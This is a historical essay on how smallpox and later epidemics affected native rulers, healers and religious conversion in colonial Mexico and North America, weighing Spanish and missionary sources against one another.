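Cuitlahuac had a stronger claim to obedience than most new rulers because he had led the attack that drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan on 30 June 1520, more than two months before his installation. The Spanish historian López de Gómara also credited him with rallying other towns through diplomacy. He died in late November or early December, after eighty days in office. McCaa found both Nahuatl and Spanish accounts that attributed his death to smallpox, although Brooks had argued that the sources gave no cause and put the death in August or September. Cuitlahuac's small son also died of smallpox.

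Other places lost several leaders at once. According to Chimalpahin, the disease killed two lords in Chalco who had ruled for 33 and 35 years, along with the first lord's adviser and the second lord's son. Most of their subjects could not have remembered the last succession. In Cuauhtitlan, north of the lake, smallpox killed two leaders, one of whom had taken office around the time the Spaniards arrived.

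The best-known victim on the Spanish side was Maxixcatzin, one of the rulers of Tlaxcala. After the Spanish defeat in June, the Mexica tried to unite all the native states against the invaders, but Maxixcatzin persuaded the Tlaxcalans to stay loyal to Cortés. He died of smallpox after that decision. The disease helped the Spaniards partly through lucky timing. If it had killed Maxixcatzin a few months earlier, Cortés might have lost his refuge and his most important ally.

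Smallpox may have killed fewer nobles than the war did. Motolinía's *Memoriales* report that the epidemic killed mostly the poor and children, while the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521 killed mostly lords and leaders. Because the poor greatly outnumbered the lords, they could have made up most of the smallpox deaths even if many lords also died of it, as other writers reported. But Motolinía's comparison is a reason not to assume that disease caused every vacancy among the lords in 1521.

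### Cuauhtemoc and the subject towns

Cuauhtemoc had at most about a month between Cuitlahuac's death and the Spanish advance into the Valley of Mexico at the end of December. That was too short for a first campaign, and McCaa argues that Cortés could therefore win over the subject towns one at a time, often by negotiation. In support, he cites a military history that attributes the Spanish victory largely to politics, including the deaths of two kings. Only Cuitlahuac died of disease, since Moctezuma had died in June as a prisoner of the Spaniards.

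Cuauhtemoc tried to keep the towns loyal by means other than a war of accession. Virginia Tech's *Smallpox in Mexico* reprints passages from Bernal Díaz, who describes him as a brave man of about 25 whose people trembled before him. When Cuauhtemoc heard that the Spaniards had taken Tepeaca, to the east, he sent messengers to all the towns, gave gold jewels to some lords and excused others from tribute. He also sent garrisons with orders to fight harder than the troops at Tepeaca had. These measures could keep a town on his side for a while, but they deprived him of revenue and men he needed to defend the capital.

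The towns that changed sides spoke mostly of their fear of Tenochtitlan, according to Cortés's third letter to the emperor (translated in *Letters of Cortes*, 1908). In January 1521, messengers from Otumba and four neighbouring towns asked his pardon and said that the lords of Tenochtitlan had threatened to destroy them if they made friends with the Spaniards. The people of Chalco said they had wanted to join him for some time but had not dared to because of a Mexica garrison. People changing sides in a war have good reason to say such things. But if the Chalca were telling the truth, they had obeyed Tenochtitlan because it could punish them, and its ruler had little legitimacy in Chalco for smallpox to destroy.

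Iztapalapa, on the lakeshore, could by contrast still carry out a planned defense shortly after smallpox killed Cuitlahuac, who had been its lord before he became emperor in Tenochtitlan. Cortés attacked the town in January, about six weeks after Cuitlahuac's death, with 200 Spaniards and several thousand allies. The inhabitants skirmished with him for two leagues, left the houses on land empty and drew his men into the part of the town that stood in the water. They had also cut a dyke between two lakes, and the water was rising behind him. Cortés got out at night, and believed that his whole force would have died if he had waited another three hours. By then his allies had killed more than 6,000 people.

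### Cortés as judge of successions

Cortés claimed that the people of Cholula, where he stopped in mid-December 1520, wanted his help in replacing their dead lords. The claim suited him, but they may really have asked, since they had reason to be polite after his men massacred many of them a year earlier.

The translations differ on whose approval was needed for the new lords. In the 1908 version, Cortés was to appoint them with the townspeople's approval, while McCaa's version requires the approval of the emperor and Cortés. The difference probably comes from the Spanish word *su*, which can mean either "their" or "your". If Cortés meant the townspeople's approval, they may have picked their own lords and had him confirm them, but if he meant the emperor's, he was claiming the choice for Spain.

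Cortés writes that the chiefs in Tlaxcala told him Maxixcatzin's lordship now belonged to his son, a boy of twelve or thirteen, and asked him to recognise the heir. Díaz, who was there, remembered disputes over who should succeed. In his account, Cortés ordered that the position go to a legitimate son, as the dead man had wished. Cortés has much more power in Díaz's version, because settling a dispute meant overruling somebody, while recognising an heir whom everyone accepted would have added little. Letting him settle the succession would also have been a larger concession in Tlaxcala than elsewhere, because the Tlaxcalans were independent of Tenochtitlan and had no overlord to consult.

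According to Díaz, the lord of Chalco had died of smallpox a few days before the Spaniards arrived in January, which fits the Florentine Codex's report that the disease had spread toward Chalco. On his deathbed, the lord told his elders to take his two sons to Cortés to be installed as rulers. Cortés gave the elder son Chalco and more than half of the subject towns, and gave the younger Tlalmanalco and the rest. In his own letter, Cortés confirms the visit and the dying lord's goodwill but mentions neither the smallpox nor the division of the lordship. Díaz also says the lord believed an ancestral prophecy about bearded rulers from the east, but this detail is hard to trust because it suits the Spaniards so well.

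Together, the accounts give a plausible sequence. A ruler died, and the rules allowed several relatives to succeed him or left the position to a child. The rival candidates needed someone powerful to settle the matter. An overlord would normally have helped decide, but the ruler of Tenochtitlan was new and was preparing for a siege. Cortés was nearby with an army. The man he chose owed him his position, and in the next dispute both sides would have reason to seek Cortés's favour. In this sequence, people only have to accept a different judge of the succession and can still believe that a town should have a lord of the proper family.

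But Cortés had started appointing rulers before the epidemic reached the highlands. While he held Moctezuma captive, he made a young prince lord of Texcoco, the second city of the Aztec alliance, with Moctezuma's approval. The Spaniards took the prince with them when they fled Tenochtitlan. He later escaped and went home, but his brother Coanacoch had taken his place and had him killed on orders from Tenochtitlan. When Cortés marched into Texcoco at the end of 1520, Coanacoch fled, and Cortés had another brother, a Christian convert called Don Fernando, recognised as lord. The few people left in the city elected him, and others came back and obeyed him. Smallpox had not created either vacancy, and Don Fernando survived because a Spanish army was living in the city.

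All the reports of Cortés's appointments discussed here come from Spaniards. McCaa notes that Cortés mentioned neither smallpox nor any such appointments in his letter of 30 October 1520, and suspects him of waiting until he could present his actions in a good light. But Cortés dates his visits to Cholula and Tlaxcala to December, after the letter, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of this silence. Díaz wrote some forty years later and had López de Gómara's history available. Still, he had no need to defend Cortés's conduct to the emperor, and he recorded quarrels that Cortés had left out. Cortés therefore probably did settle some successions, but it is less certain that people were as eager for this as he claimed.

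### Alliances made before the epidemic

Disease cannot explain how Cortés got his first allies. In the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, he says that when he left Cempoala, near the Gulf coast, on 16 August 1519, the whole province had joined him, which he counted as fifty towns and 50,000 warriors. The people told him that Moctezuma had conquered them only recently and took their sons for sacrifice. They urged him to ally with Tlaxcala, Moctezuma's old enemy. The Tlaxcalans fought him at first but became his allies that September.

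Smallpox arrived near Cempoala in April or May 1520, at least eight months after the town's people had changed sides. It reached Tlaxcala in about September, a year after the alliance there.

| Alliance or appointment | Date | Had smallpox arrived? | Reason in the Spanish accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cempoala joins Cortés | By August 1519 | No | Recent conquest by Moctezuma; sons taken for sacrifice |
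| Tlaxcala joins Cortés | September 1519 | No | Long war with Moctezuma |
| Cortés appoints a lord of Texcoco | Early 1520 | No | Cortés held Moctezuma captive |
| Cholula replaces its dead lords | December 1520 | Yes | Deaths from smallpox |
| Maxixcatzin's son succeeds him | December 1520 | Yes | Death from smallpox; a dispute, according to Díaz |
| Don Fernando becomes lord of Texcoco | January 1521 | Yes | The previous lord had fled |
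| Chalco joins Cortés | January 1521 | Yes | Fear of the Mexica; the lord's dying wish |
| Iztapalapa and other lake towns change sides | During the siege, 1521 | Yes | Raids from Chalco; Spanish victories |

The last row comes from a passage from Cortés's third letter in *Cortes Gains More Indian Allies* (Fitch, 2004). Six lake towns stayed out of the fighting until they saw the Spaniards winning every day and the Chalca began raiding them. By then they had good military reasons to give up, whatever they thought of Cuauhtemoc's right to rule.

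Smallpox therefore helped Cortés most in places that were already his allies or wanted to be, by giving him influence over who governed them. The anger at Tenochtitlan that led them to side with him predated the epidemic and came from the city's conquests and demands for tribute.

### Population loss and direct royal rule

After the war, the Crown granted encomiendas, which gave individual Spaniards the right to collect tribute and labour from particular towns. In return, these encomenderos were supposed to defend the area and have its people converted. The Crown soon saw them as a threat and tried to replace them with corregidores, salaried officials who collected tribute for the king. Its early attempts mostly failed. In Peru, the New Laws of 1542 set off a revolt in which encomenderos killed the viceroy.

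Garfias and Sellars (2017), in *From Conquest to Centralization*, argue that the fall in Mexico's Indigenous population later made it possible for the Crown to centralize its rule. Encomenderos had been useful to the Crown partly because they could put down local rebellions, which became less likely as the population fell. Encomenderos also collected less tribute, so they had less reason to resist the Crown and less money to do it.

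To test this, Garfias and Sellars compiled data on Mexican districts in 1550, 1570, 1600 and 1645. They compared each district's Indigenous population with the share of its encomiendas that the Crown had taken over. They first used a difference-in-differences design to see whether districts that lost more people moved to royal rule faster than others. This design controls for permanent differences between districts, such as distance from the capital, and for trends that affected all of them. A fall of about 60 percent in a district's population (one standard deviation in their data) was associated with an 8.4 percentage point increase in the share under royal rule.

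This comparison could mislead if harsh encomenderos had themselves caused deaths, or if something else affected both population and royal policy. Garfias and Sellars therefore also used the weather as an instrument, meaning something that affected population but should not have affected the form of government in any other way. Tree rings show which districts had a severe drought followed by heavy rain around the time of a cocoliztli outbreak. Those districts lost more people. When they used only the population differences predicted by this weather, the same 60 percent fall raised the share under royal rule by 29 percentage points.

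Both results support the argument, but neither is precise. The standard errors imply 95 percent ranges of about zero to 17 points for the first estimate and about 7 to just over 50 for the second. Garfias and Sellars suggest that errors in the population figures made the first estimate too small. The second depends on the assumption that drought mattered only through deaths, but drought also ruins harvests, which could have impoverished encomenderos directly. The study adjusts for average drought conditions, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

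The findings are only indirect evidence about native authority, because the people who lost power to the corregidores were Spaniards. The relevant claim is that rebellion became less likely. In a shorter account of the same research, Garfias and Sellars (2021) write that epidemics broke down the Indigenous institutions that had made collective action possible, and they quote the historian Friedrich Katz, who called the survivors "demoralized and disorganized". They also found that population loss had a larger effect where the danger of rebellion had been greater. That fits a loss of cohesion, but it fits equally well with their other explanation, that survivors had more land and less reason to rebel. Direct rule also doesn't always mean that a ruler has stopped worrying about revolt. Broman (2023), in *Indirect rule and mass threat*, argues that direct rule can result from a very high risk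 of mass resistance as well as from a very low one.

### What the native offices kept and lost

Encomenderos and corregidores both depended on native lords to collect tribute. Charles Gibson's *The Aztecs Under Spanish Rule* (1964) and Lockhart's *The Nahuas After the Conquest* (1992) are the standard accounts of how these lords and their towns survived. Lockhart showed that the Spaniards built encomiendas, parishes and town councils on existing altepetl because people already paid tribute and gave labour through them. Diaz-Cayeros, in *Indian Identity, Poverty and Colonial Development in Mexico*, likewise credits the encomienda with helping to preserve Indigenous identities.

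The noble families also survived, even in the defeated capital. The Spaniards hanged Cuauhtemoc in 1525 and at first governed the city's Indigenous population through nobles from outside the royal line. From the late 1530s they again appointed members of the old dynasty, who governed until 1565. The Spaniards would have struggled to collect taxes through the old rulers' nephews and grandsons if people had stopped believing in those rulers' right to govern.

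By then, the office of tlatoani had lost much of its power. A tlatoani could no longer make war or keep the tribute of conquered towns. Spanish officials introduced town councils and the post of governor, which at first often went to the tlatoani but later to other nobles as well. The Crown had the final say over who became governor. These changes resulted from military defeat and Spanish law, and the Spaniards would have wanted them even without the smallpox deaths.

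Disease did more damage to the position of the men in office, mainly because of tribute. The Crown based it on the number of households, but officials could take years to recount a town after an epidemic. Suppose a town of 1,000 households owed 1,000 pesos a year, and 400 households died out. Until the recount, the remaining 600 each owed about 1.67 pesos instead of one. The native lord had to collect this from people in mourning, and answer to the Spaniards if he could not. Each epidemic made him look more like a Spanish tax collector and less like the protector the priests had prayed for.

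Rulers also eventually had far fewer people to govern. Pomar reported in the 1580s that Texcoco, which once had 15,000 householders, now had fewer than 600. It still had a governor, a council and noble families who remembered their descent from its kings. Its rulers had mainly lost subjects and independence since 1520, and there is much less evidence that their remaining subjects denied their right to rule.

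## Did failed cures discredit priests and healers?

People went to priests and healers for protection against sickness, so an epidemic threatened their reputation more directly than a ruler's. In *Plagues and Peoples* (1976), William McNeill argued that smallpox ruined the standing of native priests throughout Spanish America. He thought this helped explain why so many survivors accepted Spanish rule and Christianity.

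### McNeill's argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Smallpox killed native people and left the Spaniards unharmed.
2. Both sides believed that a divine power decided who fell ill, so both took the difference as a sign of which side had divine favour.
3. Native people therefore lost faith in their gods and priests, and submitted to the Spaniards and their god.

Goudsblom (2021), in *Foreword to William H. McNeill (1986) De pest in de geschiedenis*, describes the question behind the book, which was how Cortés could defeat the Aztec empire with 600 men. Deaths alone do not explain it, because even if smallpox killed half of the Mexica, the survivors still greatly outnumbered the Spaniards. A collapse of belief would help explain the defeat, but so would the tens of thousands of native allies who fought for Cortés.

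When the book appeared, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books accepted this part of it, writing of the "total demoralization" of people whose conquerors seemed immune. But the reviewer found McNeill less reliable on ideas because he tended to treat religion as a biological adjustment to disease. That weakness matters here because the second and third steps are claims about what people thought, and McNeill offered little native testimony for either.

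The second step is still common in teaching. A University of Pittsburgh lecture, for example, states that neither side could explain such one-sided deaths except by divine intervention. But people on the North Carolina coast came up with several other explanations in the 1580s.

### Roanoke, 1585–86

The mathematician Thomas Hariot spent a year with the first English colony on Roanoke Island and learned some of the local Algonquian language. In his 1588 report, excerpted as *Diseases that Ravaged Indian Towns*, he wrote that people began to die within days of an English visit. About twenty died in some towns, forty in others and 120 in one, a great many for towns of that size. The oldest inhabitants remembered nothing like it. No Englishman was known to have died or fallen seriously ill.

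This is very close to the situation McNeill described, but people disagreed about what it meant. Wingina, a local ruler who was friendly with the colonists, thought their god was killing people because the colonists had asked it to. Others noticed that the English had brought no women and showed no interest in the local ones. They concluded that the colonists were immortal, men of an earlier generation who had risen from the dead. Some predicted that more English would come to kill them and take their places. They believed these future settlers were already in the air, without bodies, shooting people with invisible bullets. Another group thought the colonists themselves were shooting people with their guns, from any distance they liked.

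The healers adopted the theory of the bullets. They treated patients by sucking out blood, and they now said that the strings in this blood had been attached to the bullets. Hariot thought they were making excuses for their ignorance. But their explanation also gave them a reason to continue, because it implied that their existing treatment could remove the cause of the new disease.

Hariot was promoting Walter Raleigh's plans for a colony, and some of his story is suspiciously convenient, such as his claim that the disease struck only towns that had plotted against the English. He had much less reason to invent a long list of conflicting native opinions, several of which made the colonists look like murderers.

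Wingina's case also shows how unstable such impressions were. Hariot wrote that Wingina twice fell dangerously ill, doubted that his own priests could help, and asked the English to pray for him. Within months, Wingina had turned against the colony. Its governor, Ralph Lane, complained that local people had begun to say the English god was no god, since he let his followers go hungry. Lane accused Wingina of planning an attack, and Lane's men killed him in June 1586.

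### How much should an epidemic change someone's mind?

Bayes' theorem describes how evidence should change the odds of competing explanations. The odds of each explanation are multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true. Imagine a town that is considering three:

- Our rites work.
- The newcomers' god is stronger.
- The newcomers are sorcerers.

The numbers in this example are invented. At first people trust their rites, so the odds are 20:1:1 between the rites working and the other two explanations. Then an epidemic kills many townspeople and none of the newcomers. The probability of this is 0.1 if the rites work and 0.8 under either of the other explanations, so the odds become 2:0.8:0.8. A second epidemic of the same kind changes them to 0.2:0.64:0.64.

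| | Our rites work | Their god is stronger | They are sorcerers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| After one epidemic | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| After two epidemics | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| After converts also die | 14% | 17% | 69% |

Two epidemics are enough to destroy a very strong belief in the old rites. But they give the town no reason to join the newcomers rather than fight them, because the deaths are equally likely whether the newcomers have a powerful god or practise sorcery. Even ten epidemics would not favour one explanation over the other. McNeill's third step therefore requires other evidence that favours the god over sorcery.

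The last row shows how such evidence could point the other way. In this hypothetical case, missionaries promise to protect anyone who accepts baptism, but converts then die as often as everyone else. The probability of that outcome is, say, 0.2 if the missionaries' god is stronger, 0.5 if the old rites work, and 0.8 if the missionaries are sorcerers. The town should now strongly suspect sorcery, as many Wendat did when they accused the Jesuits.

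A threat that came true could be interpreted in more than one way. American Heritage retells a story about a French captive in New England who warned his captors that God would destroy them. They laughed and said they were too numerous for his god to kill. An epidemic struck within a year or so. Anyone who remembered the warning might have decided that the captive's god was real, but they might also have taken him for a sorcerer whose curse had worked.

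The example leaves out an explanation that mattered a great deal in practice, the belief that the rites normally worked but a god was angry or somebody had broken a rule. If this explanation starts with odds of 5 and also gives each epidemic a probability of 0.8, its probability after two epidemics is about 68 percent. The newcomers' god and sorcery are each at about 14 percent, and the simple belief that the rites work falls to 4 percent. A town that accepted this explanation would still need its priests, like the Nahuas who prayed to Tezcatlipoca.

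### Did the disease spare the newcomers and their friends?

The first step of McNeill's argument is only partly true. A sick African man who had sailed with the Spanish captain Pánfilo de Narváez brought the disease to central Mexico, where it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. An observer in Tlaxcala would have noticed that the Spaniards mostly stayed well, but also that being allied with them gave no protection.

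In *Plagues, Priests and Demons*, Reff took up McNeill's suggestion that epidemics helped Christianity to spread. He found considerable evidence that smallpox, measles and typhus moved north from central Mexico ahead of the missions. Many northern communities would therefore have watched their own healers fail before any healthy Jesuits were there for comparison. Healers could lose credit simply because their patients died, without anyone concluding that the Christian god was stronger.

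English colonists also exaggerated their own good health. In 1634 smallpox killed a sachem, or local ruler, in the Connecticut valley, along with almost all his friends and relatives. US Deadly Events' *1633-34 — Smallpox Epidemic, New England Natives, Plymouth Colonists, MA* quotes Plymouth's governor, William Bradford, who wrote that by God's providence "not one of the English" fell ill. He meant the few men at a trading post, who had looked after the sick for weeks. In Plymouth itself, an infectious fever had killed more than twenty colonists the year before, including the colony's physician, Samuel Fuller.

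The colonists' advantage also came from immunity they had acquired by catching diseases in childhood, which they could not pass on to children born in America. Jones distinguishes this immunity from inherited resistance and from the effects of hunger and exhaustion on the immune system. When smallpox reached Boston in 1721, it killed more than 800 people in a town of about 11,000. By then, native people in New England had plenty of evidence that the English god did not keep his own followers from dying of smallpox.

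In *Native American Beliefs and Medical Treatments During the Smallpox Epidemics*, a review of the historical evidence, Halverson reports that Native soldiers who caught smallpox from infected British troops during the colonial wars blamed both the French and the English, and refused to ally with either until the epidemic was over. Halverson also notes that people often blamed the Jesuits when someone died after being sprinkled with holy water. Neither reaction resembles the submission that McNeill expected. People lost confidence in the newcomers, at least for a time, but not necessarily in their own healers.

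### Martha's Vineyard

On Martha's Vineyard, an island off the coast of Massachusetts, people seem to have believed that the newcomers' religion protected them. Hiacoomes, a Wampanoag from the island, was the first native person in New England to become a Christian, according to the American Antiquarian Society's *Hiacoomes*. He had met the English settlers by 1642, and learned to speak and read their language. The missionary Thomas Mayhew the younger became his teacher.

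Epidemics struck the island in 1643 and 1645. The historian David Silverman estimates that they devastated half of its Wampanoag population, according to a Reed College study guide. Members of the Mayhew family later wrote that the people who listened to Mayhew had suffered less than others, and that Hiacoomes and his household had hardly suffered at all. They added that the unconverted Wampanoags had noticed this.

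The claim cannot be checked because no one recorded how many listeners and non-listeners fell ill. Chance could easily explain Hiacoomes's good fortune. If an epidemic kills half of a population at random, about three in every hundred households of five will lose nobody. The Mayhews would not have told this story if Hiacoomes had died. They also had reason to impress their readers, since English supporters paid for the missions and followed their progress in printed letters, such as those in Eliot, Mayhew and Whitfield's *The light appearing more and more towards the perfect day* (1651).

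The islanders converted gradually, and for several years Mayhew had only a small group of listeners. He counted 199 worshippers in 1651, including children, and more than 280 in 1652, not counting the youngest children. Eight of these converts were pawwaws, the Wampanoag healers who had been his main rivals. In the meantime, Hiacoomes had publicly dared the pawwaws to harm him by sorcery, and nothing happened to him. Islanders probably remembered this test at least as well as the epidemics, because the pawwaws had claimed in advance that they could kill him. The island's Indian church did not form until about 1670, with Hiacoomes as one of its ministers.

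In Silverman's view, Mayhew's cures during the epidemics raised his prestige and helped him win converts. The Wampanoags already expected a person with spiritual power to heal, and Mayhew competed with the pawwaws on those terms. His patients could have judged him the better healer without giving up their old ideas about what sickness was.

Silverman's *Faith and Boundaries* (2005) contains an example of how closely the new religion could fit the old. Wuttununohkomkooh, a Wampanoag woman on the Vineyard, had lost several babies and was expecting another. An invisible messenger told her that his master, the source of all life, would spare this child if she asked for mercy. She did, the boy lived, and she dedicated him to the deity who had saved him. He was born in about 1638, before the English had settled on the island. The family later identified this deity as the Christian God, and the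 boy, Japheth Hannit, became a pastor. A converted family could thus remember its conversion as beginning with a Wampanoag vision.

Other historians have stressed English coercion, promises of protected land and the appeal of a religion that could explain epidemics. In *The Church in New England Indian Community Life*, Silverman gives more weight to what the churches did for their members over the following two centuries. The churches supported the Vineyard's leading families and helped several communities remain Indian places. So although the pawwaws lost followers, the families who governed the island kept much of their authority within the new church.

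A later epidemic suggests that unequal mortality alone was not enough to discredit a religion. In the winter of 1763–64, after most of the island's Wampanoags had been Christian for generations, a fever attacked 52 of them and killed 39. The report in US Deadly Events' *1763* adds that no English person caught it there or on neighbouring Nantucket, although the English were by then much more numerous. Converts and colonists now worshipped the same god, who had apparently spared only the colonists, yet the Indian churches survived well into the nineteenth century.

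### The Cherokee healers of 1738

According to James Adair, Cherokee healers destroyed their sacred objects during an epidemic because they thought pollution had taken away the objects' power. Many retellings omit this explanation. The healers had first blamed the epidemic on young married people who had committed adultery in the fields. They told the sick to lie outdoors day and night, partly for fear that a sick person would pollute the house and kill everyone in it. They also used sweat baths followed by a plunge into the cold river. They threw away the sacred objects when their patients kept dying.

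A healer who discards a polluted tool may still believe in healing. People in the Southeast were also used to discarding old things and starting again. In neighbouring Creek towns, for example, people burned their worn-out belongings and lit a new fire every year at the Green Corn festival. Adair mocked the healers, but he did not report that Cherokees stopped going to them.

Paul Kelton has criticised histories that rest on anecdotes like this one, which Adair published 37 years after the event. In a 2004 article, which Halverson summarises, Kelton argued that Native people reduced deaths by isolating the sick, burning infected places and making smallpox part of their religious life. The Cherokees, for example, were performing a Smallpox Dance in the 1830s to keep the disease away.

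Other researchers believe native treatments increased mortality. Sweat treatments dehydrated patients, and the cold plunge could cause shock. In the early epidemics, relatives often crowded around the sick and spread the infection, because isolating someone seemed like abandonment. Halverson concludes that the two sides are mostly describing different periods. By the early eighteenth century, people in the Southeast were avoiding infected villages and warning others to stay away. By the late eighteenth century, isolation was widespread, and Cherokees were moving the sick to fields at the edge of the village.

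Kelton's evidence of isolation later in the century and of a dance in the 1830s comes too late to prove that people still trusted their healers in 1739. But Adair himself described healers who put the sick outside to protect the household. If he was right, healers were already ordering isolation during the epidemic that supposedly discredited them.

The Cherokee healers' profession recovered from whatever happened in 1738. In the late 1880s the ethnographer James Mooney collected about 600 sacred formulas, many for treating disease, that healers in North Carolina had written down in the Cherokee script. Adair's account most likely means that some healers lost confidence in their equipment in 1738 and then found other methods.

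### The titicih under Spanish rule

Nahua healers, called titicih (singular ticitl) in Nahuatl, faced three major epidemics in less than sixty years and a Church that suspected them of dealing with the devil. An essay republished by IBW21 describes them as doctors with a vast knowledge of herbs, most of them women who served the mother goddess Teteoh Innan. During a plague, the ruler was expected to call on them for help while the priests appealed to Tezcatlipoca.

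Native healers in Mexico continued to work after the conquest. In 1552, after the cocoliztli epidemic of 1545–48, a Nahua healer named Martín de la Cruz compiled a book of herbal remedies at the Franciscan college in Tlatelolco. A Nahua scholar translated it into Latin as a gift for the king of Spain. Sahagún also consulted native doctors for his encyclopaedia. The Spaniards had few physicians of their own in Mexico and wanted to learn about local plants, so they had practical reasons to respect at least this part of the healers' knowledge.

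They had much less respect for the prayers and divination that went with it. In 1629 the priest Hernando Ruiz de Alarcón finished a treatise on the "superstitions" of the Nahuas in his region south of Mexico City. He recorded many of the incantations that healers used for fevers, broken bones and childbirth, so that other priests could recognise and suppress them. That he took this trouble more than a century after the first smallpox epidemic suggests that people still consulted these healers.

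Edward Polanco's *Healing Like Our Ancestors* (2024) studies the titicih (Nahua healers) from 1535 to 1660. He argues that Spanish writers misrepresented them by forcing their work into European categories such as medicine and superstition, and that they understated the importance of women. Healers passed their knowledge from one generation to the next, adapting it along the way. Many of the surviving records come from clergy who wanted to stop them, so they are good evidence that the healers still had patients but a poor guide to what the healers believed.

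The temple priests disappeared much sooner, but it is hard to blame smallpox for this. They lost their positions because of a military defeat, whatever their followers thought of them. The Spaniards destroyed the temples, banned public sacrifice and punished people who tried to continue it. In the translation of Sahagún's *Colloquies* reprinted by Macmillan, the Nahua leaders are still "not satisfied or convinced" by the friars.

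### Why some healers kept their standing

The contrast between the temple priests and the titicih suggests that where a specialist worked mattered greatly. A priest needed a temple, public ceremonies and a ruler to pay for them, all of which a conqueror could remove, while a ticitl could treat a neighbour at home. She also did work unrelated to smallpox. If she delivered babies safely and set broken bones well, her patients still had reasons to trust her after an epidemic. A specialist whose main public duty was to prevent disasters had no such record.

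Healers also benefited when their explanation for a failure led them to try something new. The Roanoke healers fitted the disease into their existing method by looking for bullets, which may have preserved their reputation for a while but could not save any patients. Healers who blamed pollution and moved the sick out of the village were more likely to see fewer new cases, even though their theory was wrong. Over several epidemics, their neighbours could notice the difference.

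Many priests and healers died, which is easily mistaken for a loss of faith in them. Halverson reports that rituals and sacred bundles fell out of use when shamans and other elders died before they could teach anyone. In the early eighteenth century, one Native person in Carolina explained that people still held their festivals but could say little about why, because "their Old Men are dead". These people were trying to continue the old religion with much of the knowledge missing, which would have made it easier for a missionary or a prophet with new rites to fill the gap.

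A rival healer did not necessarily replace the old one, either. During the smallpox epidemic of 1782, Cree people near Hudson Bay used both European and native remedies. *Crafting a Continent* (Green 2021) notes that historians now consider "conversion" far too simple a word for most of these changes. Responses to missionaries ranged from eager acceptance to laughter and murder, and native religious practitioners kept some autonomy even where colonial rule badly weakened them. The eight pawwaws who joined Mayhew changed sides completely, but a patient who accepted a missionary's medicine could still visit a native healer afterward.

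Healers also had an advantage after an epidemic because survivors could credit them with their recovery. Halverson found that many groups who had accepted missionaries' help later returned to their own rites and gave those rites full credit for their survival, although some survivors became Christians. This is a natural mistake. If a healer treats all 100 people in a village and 40 die, the treatment may have done nothing, or even killed a few. But the people with the most reason to blame the healer are no longer alive to do so, and all 60 survivors remember being treated and then getting better.

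## Did epidemics bring about mass conversion to Christianity?

Jesuit missionaries baptised more than 400,000 people in northern Mexico between 1591 and 1650, while epidemics were killing most of the Indigenous population. The epidemics very probably made people more interested in baptism. But many of the baptised were dying, many others were infants, and some of the rest saw the ceremony as one more cure to try. Mass baptism therefore did not always mean mass conversion, in the sense of people giving up one religion for another.

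### Reff's comparison with Rome

The count of baptisms comes from Reff, who argued in *Plagues, Priests and Demons* that Christianity grew in colonial Mexico for much the same reasons as in the late Roman Empire. In both places, epidemics undermined the existing society, and people turned to Christian beliefs and rites to make sense of disease and cope with it. They also valued the charity that Christians organised, since so much else in their lives had broken down.

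The cult of the saints made conversion easier. Missionaries attacked shamans as servants of the devil, but they let converts keep some old habits in a new form. In Mexico, for example, Jesuits destroyed trees and roadside cairns that people worshipped and put up crosses in their place. The fourth-century *Life of Saint Martin* describes almost the same practice in Gaul.

Reff's argument that epidemics prepared the way for the missionaries requires the epidemics to have come first. Snipp's *Smallpox epidemics among American Indians* lists an epidemic that spread from central Mexico to Sinaloa in 1592–93 and another in "Sinaloa and northward" in 1602. The first struck just after the Jesuits arrived in 1591. The second reached areas where they had not yet settled, which fits Reff's account better. Snipp's list covers only smallpox, so other diseases may have come earlier.

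The effect of disease is easier to isolate in northern Mexico because few Spaniards settled there. According to Reff's *Indian mortality in northwestern New Spain, 1500-1678* (1991), most native communities there largely escaped exploitation by encomenderos and miners. Reff thought cattle were the only Jesuit farming innovation that mattered much at first, as a source of protein during epidemics.

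Most of the evidence comes from the thousands of letters and reports that Jesuits wrote. They knew the written lives of the early saints well, and miraculous cures were perhaps the most common scenes in them. A Jesuit who described a dying man's recovery after baptism may have been reporting what he saw, following a literary model, or both. Reff recognises this problem and thinks the missionaries borrowed from early Christian books partly because their own situation was similar to the one those books describe. That is plausible, but the borrowing also makes the Jesuit and early Christian texts look more alike than the events may have been.

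The Jesuits also had a motive to tell stories of eager converts, which helped their missionaries get money and recruits. By 1645 fewer than half of the order's members were missionaries, and those in Mexico depended on their superiors and the Crown for this support.

### What a baptism count measures

A baptism count is a running total of ceremonies. Reff reports close to 500,000 baptisms in northwestern Mexico by 1678, but his population table lists only 92,344 people alive at about that time, so most of the people baptized were dead by then. The population figure also includes the Pueblo towns, which were outside the Jesuit missions.

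Suppose that missionaries arrive in a district of 1,000 people, baptise everyone in the first year, and baptise every newborn after that. Over thirty years, disease steadily reduces the population to 500. With 40 births a year for every 1,000 people, about 900 infants are born in that time. The missionaries can truthfully report 1,900 baptisms, but only 500 Christians are alive, and nearly half of the baptisms were of infants, who did not choose to be baptised.

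Baptisms of the dying are even more misleading. A priest who baptises only people close to death will record most of his baptisms during the worst epidemics, even if no healthy person becomes interested in Christianity. A rise in baptisms during an epidemic is therefore poor evidence that it changed anyone's beliefs.

Missionaries also changed their rules for baptism. Oriol Ambrogio's *Administration and native perceptions of baptism at the Jesuit peripheries* compares northwestern Mexico with southern Chile and the Gran Chaco, a lowland region mostly in today's Argentina and Paraguay. In 1608 the Jesuit superior Diego de Torres Bollo set strict conditions for baptising people in Arauco, in southern Chile, unless they were dying. Men had to give up all but one wife, candidates had to know the doctrine by heart, and their people had to be reliably at peace with the Spaniards.

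These limits loosened after 1612, when the Spaniards adopted a policy of defensive war and the Jesuit Luis de Valdivia began to accept healthy adults. Missionaries baptised 900 people in the district of Lebu in 1613. In 1619 Valdivia was baptising 300 people a day in Arauco after only brief instruction. During a rebellion in 1655, by contrast, another Jesuit baptised just three or four healthy adults in his district. Yearly totals alone could easily make the effect of a truce look like a religious awakening.

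Even a healthy adult's baptism is weak evidence of what that person believed. Adults in northwestern Mexico usually received about eight days of instruction. In 1597, one Tepehuan man learned the main prayers and commandments in three hours, and the missionaries baptised him immediately. *Indigenous Sacraments*, a later book by the same historian, Ambrogio Gali, therefore does not use the word "conversion". No surviving texts by the peoples he studied describe an inner change of belief, so he writes only of their accepting or refusing Christian rites.

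### Baptism as a poison and a cure

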